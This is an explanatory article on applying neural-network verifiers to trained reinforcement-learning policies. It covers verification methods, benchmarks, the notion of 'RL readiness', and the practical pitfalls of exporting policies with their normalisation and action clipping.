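# RL Readiness of Neural-Network Verifiers: When a Tool Can Be Applied Directly to a Trained Reinforcement-Learning Policy

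## Trained policies, verifiers and the questions verifiers answer

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it more numerical reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. A neural-network verifier takes such a network and a stated requirement, and tries either to prove that the network meets the requirement for every input in a given set or to find an input where it fails. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) recounts that much of the work on verifiers began in computer vision and machine learning. A given verifier therefore may not be able to take a trained policy as it stands. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the ability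 to do so "RL readiness".

### From training to a fixed network

Reinforcement learning is usually formalised as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each time step the agent (the program that acts) observes the state and takes an action, and the environment returns the next state and a reward. Training aims at a high return, which is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … . Older methods used a table to store a separate value for every pair of state and action. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) explains, this is impractical when there are too many states. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰, and most robots have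 a continuous range of them. A neural network replaces the table and generalises from states seen in training to unseen ones.

After training, the policy network's weights are fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function. That function includes neither the reward nor a description of the outcomes its designers feared. A policy with an excellent average return can still act disastrously in a rare state, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to specify the requirement separately.

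Policies differ in what their outputs mean. In a value network, such as a deep Q-network, each output estimates the expected return from one action, and code outside the network picks the action with the highest score. Some systems use the opposite convention. The prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became a standard test case for verifiers, and they give the best advisory the *lowest* score (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). Under both conventions, the order of the outputs determines the action, so a requirement on the action becomes a requirement on that order.

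Other networks output the action directly, such as the acceleration command of a cruise controller, and a requirement can then set limits on that number. Still others output a probability distribution over actions, from which the running system draws at random. A requirement such as "never turns left here" is rarely strictly true of these policies, because even an unlikely action can be drawn. The requirement has to concern the probabilities, or the most probable action if the deployed code always takes that one.

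### The query

A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a condition Y on the output. The question is whether f(x) satisfies Y for every x in X. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) use this form throughout their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

In one of the ACAS Xu queries, X contains every situation in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying almost straight at one's own aircraft, which is moving at 980 feet per second or more while the other is moving at 960 or more. Y contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The property to be verified is that, with an intruder coming head-on, the network never advises the aircraft to carry on as before. The query covers all of the infinitely many situations in X, but not what happens after the advisory.

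Many sources, including Marzari and colleagues, instead define Y as the set of *bad* outputs, and the standard file format follows the same convention. The solver then searches for an input in X whose output is in Y. It reports "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists and "unsat" if none does, so "unsat" is the desired result.

A verifier can return three answers. *Proved* means no input in X breaks the requirement. *Violated* means some input does, and the tool normally supplies that input, called the counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. *Unknown* means the tool stopped without reaching either conclusion, so it is not evidence for or against the policy. In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026,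 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time and memory. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, so a complete tool with a one-minute limit may time out on most of the properties a user cares about.

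### How verifiers reach a verdict

Nearly all the difficulty of verifying a network comes from its activation functions, because the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. The most common activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes max(0, z). It leaves a positive input unchanged (the unit is active) and turns a negative one into zero (the unit is inactive). Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the whole network a linear function, and linear programming can then answer questions about it quickly.

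The methods are easier to follow on a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that adds them. The network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose the property to prove is that y stays below 1.5.

**Constraint solving** turns the network and the negated property into one system of constraints and looks for a solution, here an x with y at least 1.5. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a procedure for arithmetic with a search over yes-or-no choices, here whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice as a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z and output h, the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − b) and h ≤ Mb, with M a large constant, force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. Any solution is a counterexample,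 and ruling out every case proves the property. The toy network has four cases, and y is at most 1 in each. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, so a solver has to skip most of them when n is large. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It lets ReLU constraints fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after it has needed five repairs. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and splitting on about a tenth of them often made it unnecessary to split on the rest. Checking the head-on property took roughly eleven minutes per network on average. Another property, whose X spanned nearly the full range of encounters, timed out.

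**Bound propagation** gives up exactness for speed. It pushes the whole set X through the network layer by layer, and at each layer keeps a simple shape that is certain to contain every possible value. The simplest shape is an interval. In the toy network, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct, but 2 is more than 1.5, so the answer is "unknown". The intervals don't capture that the two ReLUs can never both be 1. The CROWN method, which Everett explains, preserves some of that connection by bounding the network with linear functions of the input. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so the sum is at most 1 and the property holds. Tighter shapes usually take longer to compute, and these relaxations get looser as X grows.

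A proof by bounds requires the computed set to lie entirely inside the acceptable outputs. If it lies entirely outside, every input in X is a violation, which is how Marzari and colleagues define "violated" for methods of this kind. Often the set lies partly inside and partly outside, and the bounds alone do not determine whether the property holds.

**Branch and bound** handles the straddling cases. It splits an undecided problem into smaller ones, computes bounds for each, discards those it can prove, and splits the rest again. In the toy problem, splitting at x = 0 is enough even with plain intervals. Between 0 and 1 the second ReLU is always zero, so the sum is at most 1, and the other half is symmetric. A split can divide the input set or fix one ReLU as active in one branch and inactive in the other. In a ReLU network, splitting on ReLUs always terminates, because after finitely many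 splits nothing nonlinear remains and a linear program can decide each branch. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors and, as Ladner and colleagues report, also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Most serious tools mix methods from the three families.

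Better engineering is unlikely to remove the bad cases altogether. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this feature, and no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their argument encodes 3-SAT puzzles as networks. A 3-SAT puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three terms. A single ReLU can compute a clause, since 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of the q's is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. If the network adds up n clauses and the verifier searches for an input that gives an output of n, any input it finds solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every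 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) closed gaps in the original proof. For example, network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force each one close to 0 or 1. The original proof does this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for some tiny ε, but x = 0.5 also passes because both terms are zero there. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem takes only polynomial time once one has guessed which ReLUs are active, so the difficulty lies in finding the right guess. The problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so shallow policies are not exempt. These results concern the worst case. For a particular policy and a small X, most ReLUs may be stuck in one state, and the query can be easy.

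### File formats and competitions

Two file formats let different verifiers read the same query. ONNX is a general format for storing neural networks, and ordinary software uses it to run them. VNN-LIB is a text format for the input set and the output condition. For the toy network, the heart of a VNN-LIB file would be two lines:

```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X_0) (<= X_0 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
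```

The first line gives X and the second describes the violation. The network stays in its own ONNX file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the format keeps the two separate so that a tool can verify the same file that will be deployed, not a rewritten copy. But version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, so people with several networks first merged them into a new ONNX file, and then verified something other than what they ran. Version 2.0, released in 2026, accepts several networks and lets the user declare number types. ONNX still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Solvers also often treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas the computer that runs it rounds at every step.

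VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020 and tests verifiers on networks alone. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2026 edition had 3,618 tasks in 30 benchmark sets. Many of the sets use image classifiers, but ACAS Xu and a few others come from control. The rules have changed because of rounding. Ladner and colleagues now rerun every counterexample in a fixed version of the reference software, and a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the specification exactly.

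ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition on the verification of continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural-network controllers. Differential equations describe how a physical system moves, and the network supplies the control input in a closed loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, call the two competitions complementary. In ARCH-COMP's cruise-control task, the car ahead suddenly slows down, and a tool has to show that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds, from every starting position and speed in a small range. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so the proof has to cover fifty consecutive decisions. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks in 2026, and the organisers do not rank the tools. Some of the controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller rather than by reinforcement learning. This makes no difference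 to a verifier, because it works on the trained weights.

### Testing a policy and proving a property

Developers normally judge a policy by simulating it many times from different starting states, recording the return and counting the collisions. If the simulator is accurate, a collision is strong evidence of a fault. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because in a continuous state space there are always infinitely many states that no run visited.

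SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entry, samples inputs, then searches from the most promising ones for the network's most extreme outputs. If the extremes it finds satisfy the property, it may report "unsat" without proving that no violation exists. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the search may miss the true extreme. A simulated failure can also need checking. The ARCH-COMP tool CORA starts with random simulations, and when one violates the requirement, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before reporting a violation.

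A proof covers all of X but nothing outside it, and a query on the network alone covers only one decision. Sampled runs leave gaps, but they include the effect of each action on the next state. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run. A proof about one decision cannot expose this drift, but simulation might.

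In the ACAS Xu study, about eleven hours of search produced a counterexample to one property. It confirmed a discrepancy, already seen in simulations, between the network and the lookup table it was trained to approximate. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove the discrepancy.

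## What "RL readiness" means and how tools have been rated

Marzari and colleagues count a verification method as RL-ready if a user can apply it directly to a trained RL policy, without substantial abstraction or reformulation. The comparison table in their survey rates each method's readiness as Yes, Partial or No.

The survey's three other axes describe the answer a method gives. A formal method reasons about every input in a set, whereas a probabilistic one estimates how likely a violation is or attaches a level of confidence to its answer. A step-wise method checks single decisions, and a multi-step method checks whole runs, in which each action changes the next observation. Guarantees range from a proof without exceptions to a statement with a small chance of being wrong. (The survey's conclusion lists the verification objective as an axis in place of guarantee strength, so the scheme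 is somewhat loose.) Readiness instead describes the work a user with a policy has to do before getting any answer.

Marzari and colleagues give a Yes to "Neural Lyapunov" verification, which proves that a controller brings a physical system to rest at a goal. They give a Partial to PREMAP, a tool that maps which inputs lead to a given kind of output, and a No to a method for Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The No fits the survey's points elsewhere that a Transformer's attention and softmax operations break the piecewise-linear assumptions behind many verifiers, and that a Transformer policy acts on a history of varying length. The Yes and the Partial are much harder to derive from the definition, and the survey gives no scoring rule for the column.

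### The tool's abstraction and the user's

Taken literally, "without abstraction" would rule out most of the verifiers that people run on policies. Bound propagation, for example, analyzes an over-approximation of the network. Landers and Doryab classify such methods as "abstraction-based verification".

This abstraction does not invalidate a proof, because the tool's bounds contain every value that the network can produce. If the bounds are too loose, the tool returns "unknown" and the user loses some computing time.

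An abstraction that the user builds can fail in a worse way, because the verifier's output does not show that the abstraction is wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car driven by a learned policy never hits the car ahead, and writes equations of motion in which the brakes act instantly, although the real brakes take a fifth of a second. A sound verifier may well return "proved", and the proof will be correct for the equations but may not hold for the real car.

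Some user-built abstractions include an error margin. Landers and Doryab describe a method by Gupta and Hwang for systems with unknown dynamics. It trains a network to predict how the state will change, measures the prediction errors on held-out data, and adds to each prediction an error term that can take any value in a range based on those measurements. The analysis then covers every run possible with those errors. The result is sound if the range contains the network's true error in every state that matters, which held-out data can make plausible but can't prove.

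The tool can also build the abstraction itself, so the user doesn't have to. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, discuss a method by Vinzent and colleagues that uses predicate abstraction. The method groups states by which of a few true-or-false conditions they satisfy, then checks whether the policy can reach a group that contains an unsafe state. In the original version the user had to supply the conditions, which Mazouni and colleagues consider a serious drawback. Vinzent and Hoffmann then automated the choice with counterexample-guided refinement, which starts from a coarse grouping and refines it whenever the grouping produces a violation that could not occur in the real system. The user must still supply a formal model of the decision problem.

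The definition is most workable if it counts only the abstraction a user must build and justify. It would then exclude a tool that needs a hand-written model of the brakes, but not one that uses bound propagation internally. However, a tool's internal abstraction can be so coarse that the tool is useless. A tool could meet this definition and still return "unknown" on every query, leaving the user with no information about the policy. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar problem with verifiers for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. These tools often over-approximate the possible memory states so coarsely that the results are overly conservative or inconclusive.

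### Exact and approximate reformulation

Reformulation means rewriting the policy, the requirement or the environment so that a tool will accept it. An exact reformulation leaves the meaning unchanged, so the tool's verdict also holds for the original problem. Even an exact reformulation can involve a lot of rewriting.

Verisig, for example, which Landers and Doryab describe, handles networks whose activation is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It translates the network into a hybrid system, which mixes continuous change with jumps between modes, as a thermostat does, so that existing tools for such systems can analyze it. Verisig introduces an artificial time t and defines g(t) = σ(tx), which equals 0.5 at t = 0 for every x and σ(x) at t = 1. In between, g follows the differential equation dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g). For x = 2, g climbs from 0.5 to about 0.88, which is σ(2). Each neuron becomes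 a quantity that evolves by such an equation, and each layer becomes a mode. The resulting hybrid system replaces the network entirely and computes exactly the same outputs.

Even an exact rewrite can take a lot of computation to verify. One way to check a run of t decisions is to chain t copies of the policy, with the environment's transition rule between them. Landers and Doryab note that for a network of n nodes, this amounts to verifying a single network of t·n nodes, which raises the worst case from 2ⁿ combinations to 2ᵗⁿ. For a policy with 300 ReLUs, checking fifty decisions means verifying a network with 15,000 ReLUs.

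An approximate reformulation changes the meaning, sometimes by very little. Mixed-integer solvers need linear constraints, so users have to replace a system's true dynamics with a piecewise-linear approximation, as Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. To apply a proof about the approximation to the original, the user also needs to know how far apart the two can be. Suppose a simplified network g stays within δ of the real network f on the whole input set. Proving that g stays below 1.5 − δ then proves that f stays below 1.5. If the policy picks the action with the highest score, f always picks the same action as g when g's top action leads by more than 2δ everywhere in the set. The lead has to exceed 2δ because the error could lower the top action's score by δ and raise the runner-up's by δ.

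An approximate reformulation is a sound abstraction if it comes with such a bound. Otherwise, the user has verified something other than the trained policy. Landers and Doryab make this point about a method by Zhu and colleagues, which searches for a short program that imitates a neural policy and proves the program safe. The proof does not apply to the network, which still makes the decisions while the program intervenes to steer the agent away from unsafe states.

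"Substantial reformulation" could refer to the amount of rewriting or to the change in meaning, and the survey's column doesn't separate them. Verisig rewrites every neuron without changing the meaning, while a small adjustment to the equations of motion can make a false property provable. The change in meaning matters far more to someone who needs a guarantee, but someone choosing a tool may care more about the amount of rewriting.

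### What counts as a trained RL policy

The word "directly" has a similar problem, because a method can be direct in one respect and very indirect in another. ProVe, a tool that Mazouni and colleagues review, splits the input space into smaller and smaller boxes until the policy's preferred action is unambiguous in each. It needs access to the network's weights, but no knowledge of how the environment behaves. However, the user has to translate the safety requirement into statements about which action the policy should take in which situation. Deep statistical model checking, covered in the same review, treats the policy as a black box and queries it for actions while simulating runs, so the architecture hardly matters. But it needs a formal, executable model of the whole decision problem. It's hard to say which method is more direct, because the answer depends on whether a team has a good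 simulator or access to the weights.

"Trained RL policy" also covers a wide range. The benchmarks in the survey by Marzari and colleagues use only fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions, and they test robustness to sensor noise one decision at a time. Many deployed policies are different. According to *RAVE*, which proposes approximations for more realistic systems, earlier techniques assumed that the policy was deterministic and that the user knew the environment's transition function. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) drops the first assumption. Its method accepts stochastic policies trained with any RL algorithm. The user supplies a Markov decision process and a formula in a logic that can express requirements such as "the probability of a collision within 100 steps is below 1%", and the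 model checker Storm checks the policy against the formula. The method places few restrictions on the policy, but it depends entirely on the user's model of the environment.

A verifier may also require a policy to be trained in a particular way. Landers and Doryab describe a method by Jin and colleagues that trains the network on intervals instead of exact states. For example, the state (0.23, 1.4) might become the intervals 0 to 0.25 and 1 to 1.5. Verification then uses the same intervals. The method produces a trained RL policy, but someone who already has a policy trained on exact states would have to train a new one before using the method.

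### Two ratings that are hard to explain

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes a ReLU network, a box of inputs and a set of outputs described by linear inequalities. The preimage is the exact set of inputs in the box that lead to those outputs. The tool returns two regions of the box, one inside the preimage and one that contains it. In the absolute-value network from the previous section, the preimage of "y is at least 0.5" consists of the inputs from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.

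An RL user does not have to simplify anything here. Zhang and colleagues' running example is a small network that assigns a position to one of four parking lots, and the condition "the network picks lot 1" becomes three inequalities, y₁ ≥ y₂, y₁ ≥ y₃ and y₁ ≥ y₄. A value network with four actions has the same form, so "the policy picks action 1" can be written the same way without loss. Marzari and colleagues define the preimage problem with the same three ingredients as the ordinary step-wise query. They also report runs of PREMAP on policies for CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and Dubin's rejoin (an aircraft-formation task), the same policies on which methods they rate Yes were run. PREMAP covered at least three quarters of the unsafe inputs each time.

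It is unclear why PREMAP is rated Partial. The rating might reflect that it returns approximations, which Zhang and colleagues call a "preimage abstraction". But both regions come with proofs, and the abstraction is the tool's own, as in any bound-propagation verifier. The rating might instead reflect how slowly the tool runs on larger policies, but then it would measure something other than readiness. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues write that knowing where unsafe decisions happen pushes verification in the direction of RL readiness, because developers can use this information to collect more training data in risky regions or to design a safety mechanism. Readiness there seems to mean usefulness to RL developers, and by that meaning a preimage tool should score especially well.

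The Yes for Neural Lyapunov verification raises the opposite difficulty, because the user of Yang and colleagues' method has to supply a lot, including equations that give the next state for every state and control input. A proof also needs a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and lower after each step. The method trains this function together with the controller, using violations of the Lyapunov condition to guide the learning, so there is no separately trained RL policy to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) also describes training the two together.

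Using such a policy with this method would not be easy. The energy is zero at the goal and the condition requires that it not rise, so the controller must hold the system perfectly still there. Yang and colleagues guarantee this by subtracting the network's output at the goal from its output everywhere, then adding back the control value that keeps the system at rest. Training a policy only to collect reward doesn't ensure this property. If the policy applies even a tiny torque to a pendulum that is already upright, the condition fails. The user could subtract the offset and deploy the corrected policy, or move the goal to wherever the system comes to rest under the original policy, but they would still need to find a Lyapunov function that fits.

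The Yes rating is still partly justified. The final check runs after training and treats the controller, the dynamics and the Lyapunov function as one computation, without a piecewise-linear approximation of the dynamics. A user who already has all three would have little left to simplify. This approach therefore requires less abstraction than the older mixed-integer one.

Both ratings would follow from a rule that gives a Yes to methods designed for control that give results about whole runs, and a Partial to general network tools that someone has also tried on policies. The survey may have used roughly this rule. But the rule would measure how relevant a method's results are to RL, while the definition is about how much a user has to abstract or reformulate.

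### Speed, soundness and maturity

RL readiness implies very little about the quality of a tool's answers. A program that always prints "unknown" is trivially sound, and it would also be perfectly RL-ready because it accepts any policy without modification.

Real tools show the same gap. Methods that compute a preimage exactly can take a small ReLU policy without simplification, but they scale poorly: on larger policies they split the input space into so many pieces that they run out of memory. RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), gives up some soundness instead. It learns the shape of the preimage from samples, using methods inspired by random forests, and its guarantees hold with high confidence rather than certainty. A small share of the inputs it reports as unsafe may be safe. It requires no more preparation than PREMAP but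 gives a weaker guarantee.

Software maturity is easy to confuse with RL readiness, partly because developers use "ready" for both. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster successor to PREMAP that also handles convolutional networks, and concludes that the tool is ready for deployment in developing, debugging and certifying networks. It supports this conclusion with better benchmark performance and a range of uses, including robustness to patch attacks on images, outlier detection and fairness. The conclusion is about the tool in general and doesn't establish whether it will load a given policy. The paper also leaves Transformers and larger convolutional networks to future work.

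Marzari and colleagues would probably resist drawing these distinctions too sharply, since they describe scalability, coverage of architectures and maturity of tooling as tightly coupled. In practice, they often are. For example, Yang and colleagues had to extend the verifier α,β-CROWN to handle trigonometric functions before it could check their systems. Until then, a user with a pendulum system would have had to approximate the sine by hand. The update changed the tool's readiness but not its method, so any readiness rating should include the tool's version number.

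### One label, or one answer per combination

A coarse label helps newcomers decide which tool to try first. They face dozens of methods, most of them tested on image classifiers or on control problems with known equations, and a "No" can save them weeks of work on an unsuitable one. They don't need a theory of abstraction to make this choice, and a rough rating that is usually right helps them more than a careful appendix that few would read.

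Still, readiness should be rated for a combination of tool, policy and property, not for a tool alone. Consider a verifier for single decisions and a ReLU policy for CartPole. To check whether a little sensor noise can change the policy's action in a given state, the user can write down the property and run the tool within the hour. To check whether the pole stays up for 200 steps, the same user also needs a model of the cart and the pole, and some way to chain the steps together. The tool and the policy are the same in both cases, but only the first property can be checked directly. This is consistent with the survey's advice that the choice of tool depends on whether a method's assumptions and guarantees match the RL setting.

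Earlier surveys avoided the problem by not rating readiness. Landers and Doryab sort methods by what they do, and note that the categories overlap. Some methods reduce the policy to a simpler form, others construct a barrier function that keeps the agent away from unsafe states, and the rest use reachability analysis or model checking. A method's category often indicates what the user must provide, but not reliably. Model checking always needs a transition relation, for instance, but reachability methods differ in what they need. Verisig requires a model of the system, while Gupta and Hwang's method learns one from data.

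Mazouni and colleagues reviewed 18 papers from 2018 to early 2023, on testing as well as verification. They sort these by technique too, but for most methods they also record whether it needs the network's weights, whether it needs a model of the problem, and what else the user must supply. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, make this a principle for robotics: for each verification method they state the approach, the specifications it supports, and the assumptions it makes about the environment and the policy. Recorded in this way, several methods look quite different from one another even where a single label might be the same:

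| Method | Policies it takes | What the user must supply | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProVe | Networks with accessible weights | Requirements in terms of actions; no model of the environment | Mazouni and colleagues |
| Deep statistical model checking | Any policy that can be queried | A formal, executable model of the decision problem | Mazouni and colleagues |
| Storm with a trained policy | Stochastic policies from any RL algorithm | A Markov decision process and a temporal-logic formula | Gross and Spieker |
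| PREMAP | Feed-forward ReLU networks | An input box and linear conditions on the output | Zhang and colleagues |
| Neural Lyapunov control | Controllers trained together with their certificate | Equations of motion, a goal state and a region to certify | Yang and colleagues |

A table like this takes longer to read than a column of Yes, Partial and No, and few people would finish one with forty rows. A short condition after each rating might be enough. PREMAP would get "yes, for single decisions of ReLU policies", and Neural Lyapunov verification would get "yes, if you know the equations of motion and can train the controller yourself".

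## Turning a trained policy into a network a verifier can read

A verifier loads a network from a file, usually in the ONNX format, but a deployed policy includes every step from raw observation to executed action. On a robot, for example, software rescales the sensor readings, runs the network, picks an action from its outputs, and clips that action to the range the motors accept. If the file contains only the network, the user has to account for the other steps before a proof applies to the robot.

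### What the exported file leaves out

The *Exporting models* guide for Stable Baselines3, a widely used Python library for reinforcement learning, gives a short script that exports a trained policy to ONNX. For camera images, the exported file includes the step that divides each pixel by 255, because the library does this inside the policy. The guide warns that for continuous actions, such as a torque, the file omits the last step, which clips or rescales the action. The file also omits the normalisation of other observations, because the library does this in a wrapper around the environment and saves the wrapper's settings separately. One web demo linked from the guide provides these settings in a JSON file alongside the ONNX file.

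A file exported from PPO (proximal policy optimisation, one of the most common training algorithms) has three outputs: the action, an estimate of future reward, and the log-probability of the action. Deleting the last two doesn't change the action, and is usually worthwhile because version 1.0 of VNN-LIB expects a single output and the log-probability can add operations that a verifier does not support.

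The guide's script ends with a test that compares the ONNX file with the original policy on an observation of all zeros. This catches a broken export but not a missing normalisation or clipping step, because the comparison leaves out both steps. A better test records raw observations and executed actions from the running system, then checks that the file, with any steps the user has added, produces the same actions from those observations.

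exploy's *Exporter Tutorial* takes this approach. exploy is an exporter for robot policies that writes the calculation of the observation, the network and the processing of the action to one ONNX file. If the policy uses its own previous action as part of the observation, that action becomes an extra input and output of the file. exploy then runs the original environment and the file side by side and compares them at every step. Other exporters cover part of the path: SJTU MVASL Robotics' *onnx exporter* embeds the normalisation, and ProtoMotions has an option to include the action processing.

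A complete file is closer to the deployed policy but can be harder to verify. In one of exploy's examples, the policy needs the velocity of a robot's body in the body's own frame of reference, which the software calculates by rotating the velocity according to the body's orientation. The rotation multiplies one input by another, which layers of weights and ReLUs cannot do exactly. The user can instead cut the file after the rotation and write the query in terms of the rotated velocity. This doesn't change the network, but the new input set must contain every rotated velocity that the intended situations can produce. If the set is larger than that, a proof still holds, but some counterexamples may be impossible in practice.

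### Normalisation and the units of the query

Stable Baselines3 normalises an input x to x′ = (x − μ)/σ. Here μ is the input's running mean and σ = √(v + 10⁻⁸), where v is its running variance and the 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. The library then clips x′ to between −10 and 10.

If the clip can be ignored, normalisation can be folded into the first layer of the network. That layer computes Wx′ + b, where x′ = (x − μ)/σ, and this equals (W/σ)x + (b − Wμ/σ). A layer with weights W/σ and bias b − Wμ/σ therefore produces the same result from the raw reading x. With several inputs, each has its own σ, which divides the matching column of W. For example, if W = 2, b = 0.5, μ = 1 and σ = 0.25, the new weight is 8 and the new bias is −7.5. A reading of 1.05 normalises to 0.2, and the original layer computes 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9. The new layer computes 8 × 1.05 − 7.5, which is also 0.9.

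The rewrite is exact for readings within 10σ of the mean, here from −1.5 to 3.5. Ordinary readings rarely fall outside such a range, but a query about a faulty sensor might include some that do. In that case, the user can build the clip from two ReLUs, since clipping z to [l, h] equals l + max(0, z − l) − max(0, z − h).

Converting the query instead of the network is equally exact. An interval from a to c becomes one from (a − μ)/σ to (c − μ)/σ, and the network file stays as exported. However, any counterexample comes out in normalised units and has to be converted back.

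Doing neither is an easy mistake to make and a hard one to notice. Suppose a sensor is accurate to ±0.05 and σ is 0.25. In the network's units, the noise is ±0.2. A user who loads the bare network and enters ±0.05 has checked only readings within ±0.0125 of the nominal value, a quarter of the intended range. With four such inputs, the box has 1/256 of the intended volume. The verifier may return "proved", which is correct for that small box, and nothing in its output reveals the error. (The nominal value needs converting too, or the box will be in the wrong place as well as too small.)

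When σ is above 1, the verifier instead checks a wider range of readings than intended. With σ = 5, an entry of ±0.05 covers real readings within ±0.25, so the verifier may report a violation at a reading the sensor would never give. This error is less dangerous, because a user who tries to reproduce the counterexample on the real system will probably find the cause.

The statistics also have to stay fixed. Stable Baselines3 keeps updating μ and σ while the wrapper is in training mode. If a team deploys the policy in that mode, the mapping from readings to actions slowly changes even though the weights don't, and a proof that used earlier values of μ and σ no longer applies.

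*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the mismatch between a problem's own quantities and the network's numbers the "embedding gap". Its examples include normalisation and yes-or-no inputs that the network receives as 0 or 1. Users commonly give the verifier the whole interval from 0 to 1 for such an input, because checking each case separately takes a lot of computation. A proof over the interval covers both real values, but a counterexample at 0.97 is meaningless. For a robot arm with a sensor that detects whether its gripper is open, an exact check would take two queries, one with the input set to 0 and one with it set to 1. Ten such inputs would need 1,024 queries.

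Cordeiro and colleagues want users to write the requirement in ordinary units and define the conversion once, so that a compiler can produce the low-level query. When they wrote, the specification language Vehicle was the only attempt at this. Until such tools are common, users have to do the conversion by hand. It takes a few lines of arithmetic, so it is hardly a substantial reformulation, but a mistake in it can make a proof almost worthless.

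### From the network's output to the executed action

A similar problem arises at the network's output. Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies* has two ways of keeping a continuous action within its limits. Some policies squash the output into the range from −1 to 1 with tanh, an S-shaped curve, and the library then rescales it to the action's real range. Others produce a number of any size, which the library clips to the limits.

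Soft actor-critic (SAC), another common training algorithm, squashes the network's output with tanh. The export guide gives the formula for rescaling this output, s, as low + 0.5(s + 1)(high − low). If a motor accepts torques from −2 to 2, the executed torque is 2s. Suppose the torque must never exceed 1 in some set of states. A user who checks the exported file against "output at most 1" will get a proof at once for any policy, because tanh never exceeds 1. The correct condition is that s is at most 0.5.

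The file can omit the final tanh. Because tanh is always increasing, tanh(m) is at most 0.5 exactly when m is at most about 0.549. Ending the network before the tanh and changing the limit from 0.5 to about 0.549 gives an exact query with one fewer nonlinear function.

For PPO, the library clips actions by default, and leaving the clip out of the file usually causes a false alarm. The network may output a torque of 3 when the motor executes 2, so the file without the clip violates "the torque never exceeds 2", even though the deployed policy always satisfies it. Adding two ReLUs per action to the file, arranged as in the formula above, reproduces the clip exactly.

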